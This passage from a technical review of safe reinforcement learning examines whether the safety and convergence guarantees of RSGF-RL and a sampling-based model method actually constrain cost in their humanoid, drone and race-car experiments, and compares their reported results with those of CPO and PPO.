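The network for the squatting task has about 164,000 weights between its hidden layers alone, and training took about 6,000 updates. If B = 1, ε = 0.1 and the failure probability for the whole run is 5%, each update needs at least 820 million rollouts. The experiments used 4,096 parallel simulations of 24 steps each, while a full episode has 500 steps.

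Even with that many rollouts, the guarantee would not limit the humanoid's cost. The permitted violation includes a term of at least ε²/(2ab), and the humanoid runs used a = 0.00002 and b = 1. With ε = 0.1, this term is at least 250, which is more than the maximum possible discounted cost of 100. On the drone, where a was 0.1, the term could be as small as 0.05, but the required number of rollouts would still be in the hundreds of millions. The theorem also adds terms for the bias of PPO-style estimates, for which Mestres and colleagues have no tight bounds.

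The step size in the humanoid runs was also too large. With b = 1, the safety theorem requires a step size below 1/L, where L is the smoothness constant of the cost. The runs used 0.5, which meets this condition only if L is below 2. For the linear Gaussian policy with all constants equal to 1, L⋆ is 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the rollout requirement or the step-size condition of their convergence theorem. They also call their safety guarantees loose compared with the safety achieved in practice. Over five runs of the squatting task, RSGF-RL violated the height limit less often than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, with a similar reward. Plain PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. On the real drone, the policy avoided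 obstacles and stayed within the arena.

The CPO runs in this comparison used r = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the values in the worked example, with a cost limit of 0. For both algorithms, then, the theory allowed far more violation than the task could produce, and it could not have been used to predict which would be safer.

The cost limit also differs from the safety that the user wants, which is a high probability that an episode contains no violation. Constraining this probability directly tended to stall learning, so Mestres and colleagues constrained a cumulative cost instead. Without discounting, meeting the limit on this cost keeps the probability of a violation at or below 10% in the humanoid tasks. However, they trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 because it worked better. For episodes of 500 steps, their formula then gives an upper bound of 3, which is uninformative because a probability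 cannot exceed 1. A robot could break the height limit in the last two steps of every episode and still satisfy the discounted constraint.

### Sampling possible environments

An agent can also stay within a cost limit by learning a model of the environment and accounting for the model's uncertainty. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw many possible models and choose a policy that keeps the expected cost within a tightened limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to the real environment, the policy is safe in that environment too. The tightening grows with the square of the episode length, much as CPO's permitted excess grows with 1/(1 − γ)².

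The number of models needed for the proof grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In the race-car experiment, the observation had 45 dimensions. At that size, 95% confidence requires about 18 billion models, even if the environment differs only moderately from the initial model (a norm bound of 1) and the formula's other term takes its most favourable value.

Vignola and colleagues call this a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, their method stayed within the limit throughout five runs, while a version that used only the average model violated it. On the real car, they used an ensemble of neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They first trained the model and policy on recorded real-world data, and the car then remained safe in three runs.
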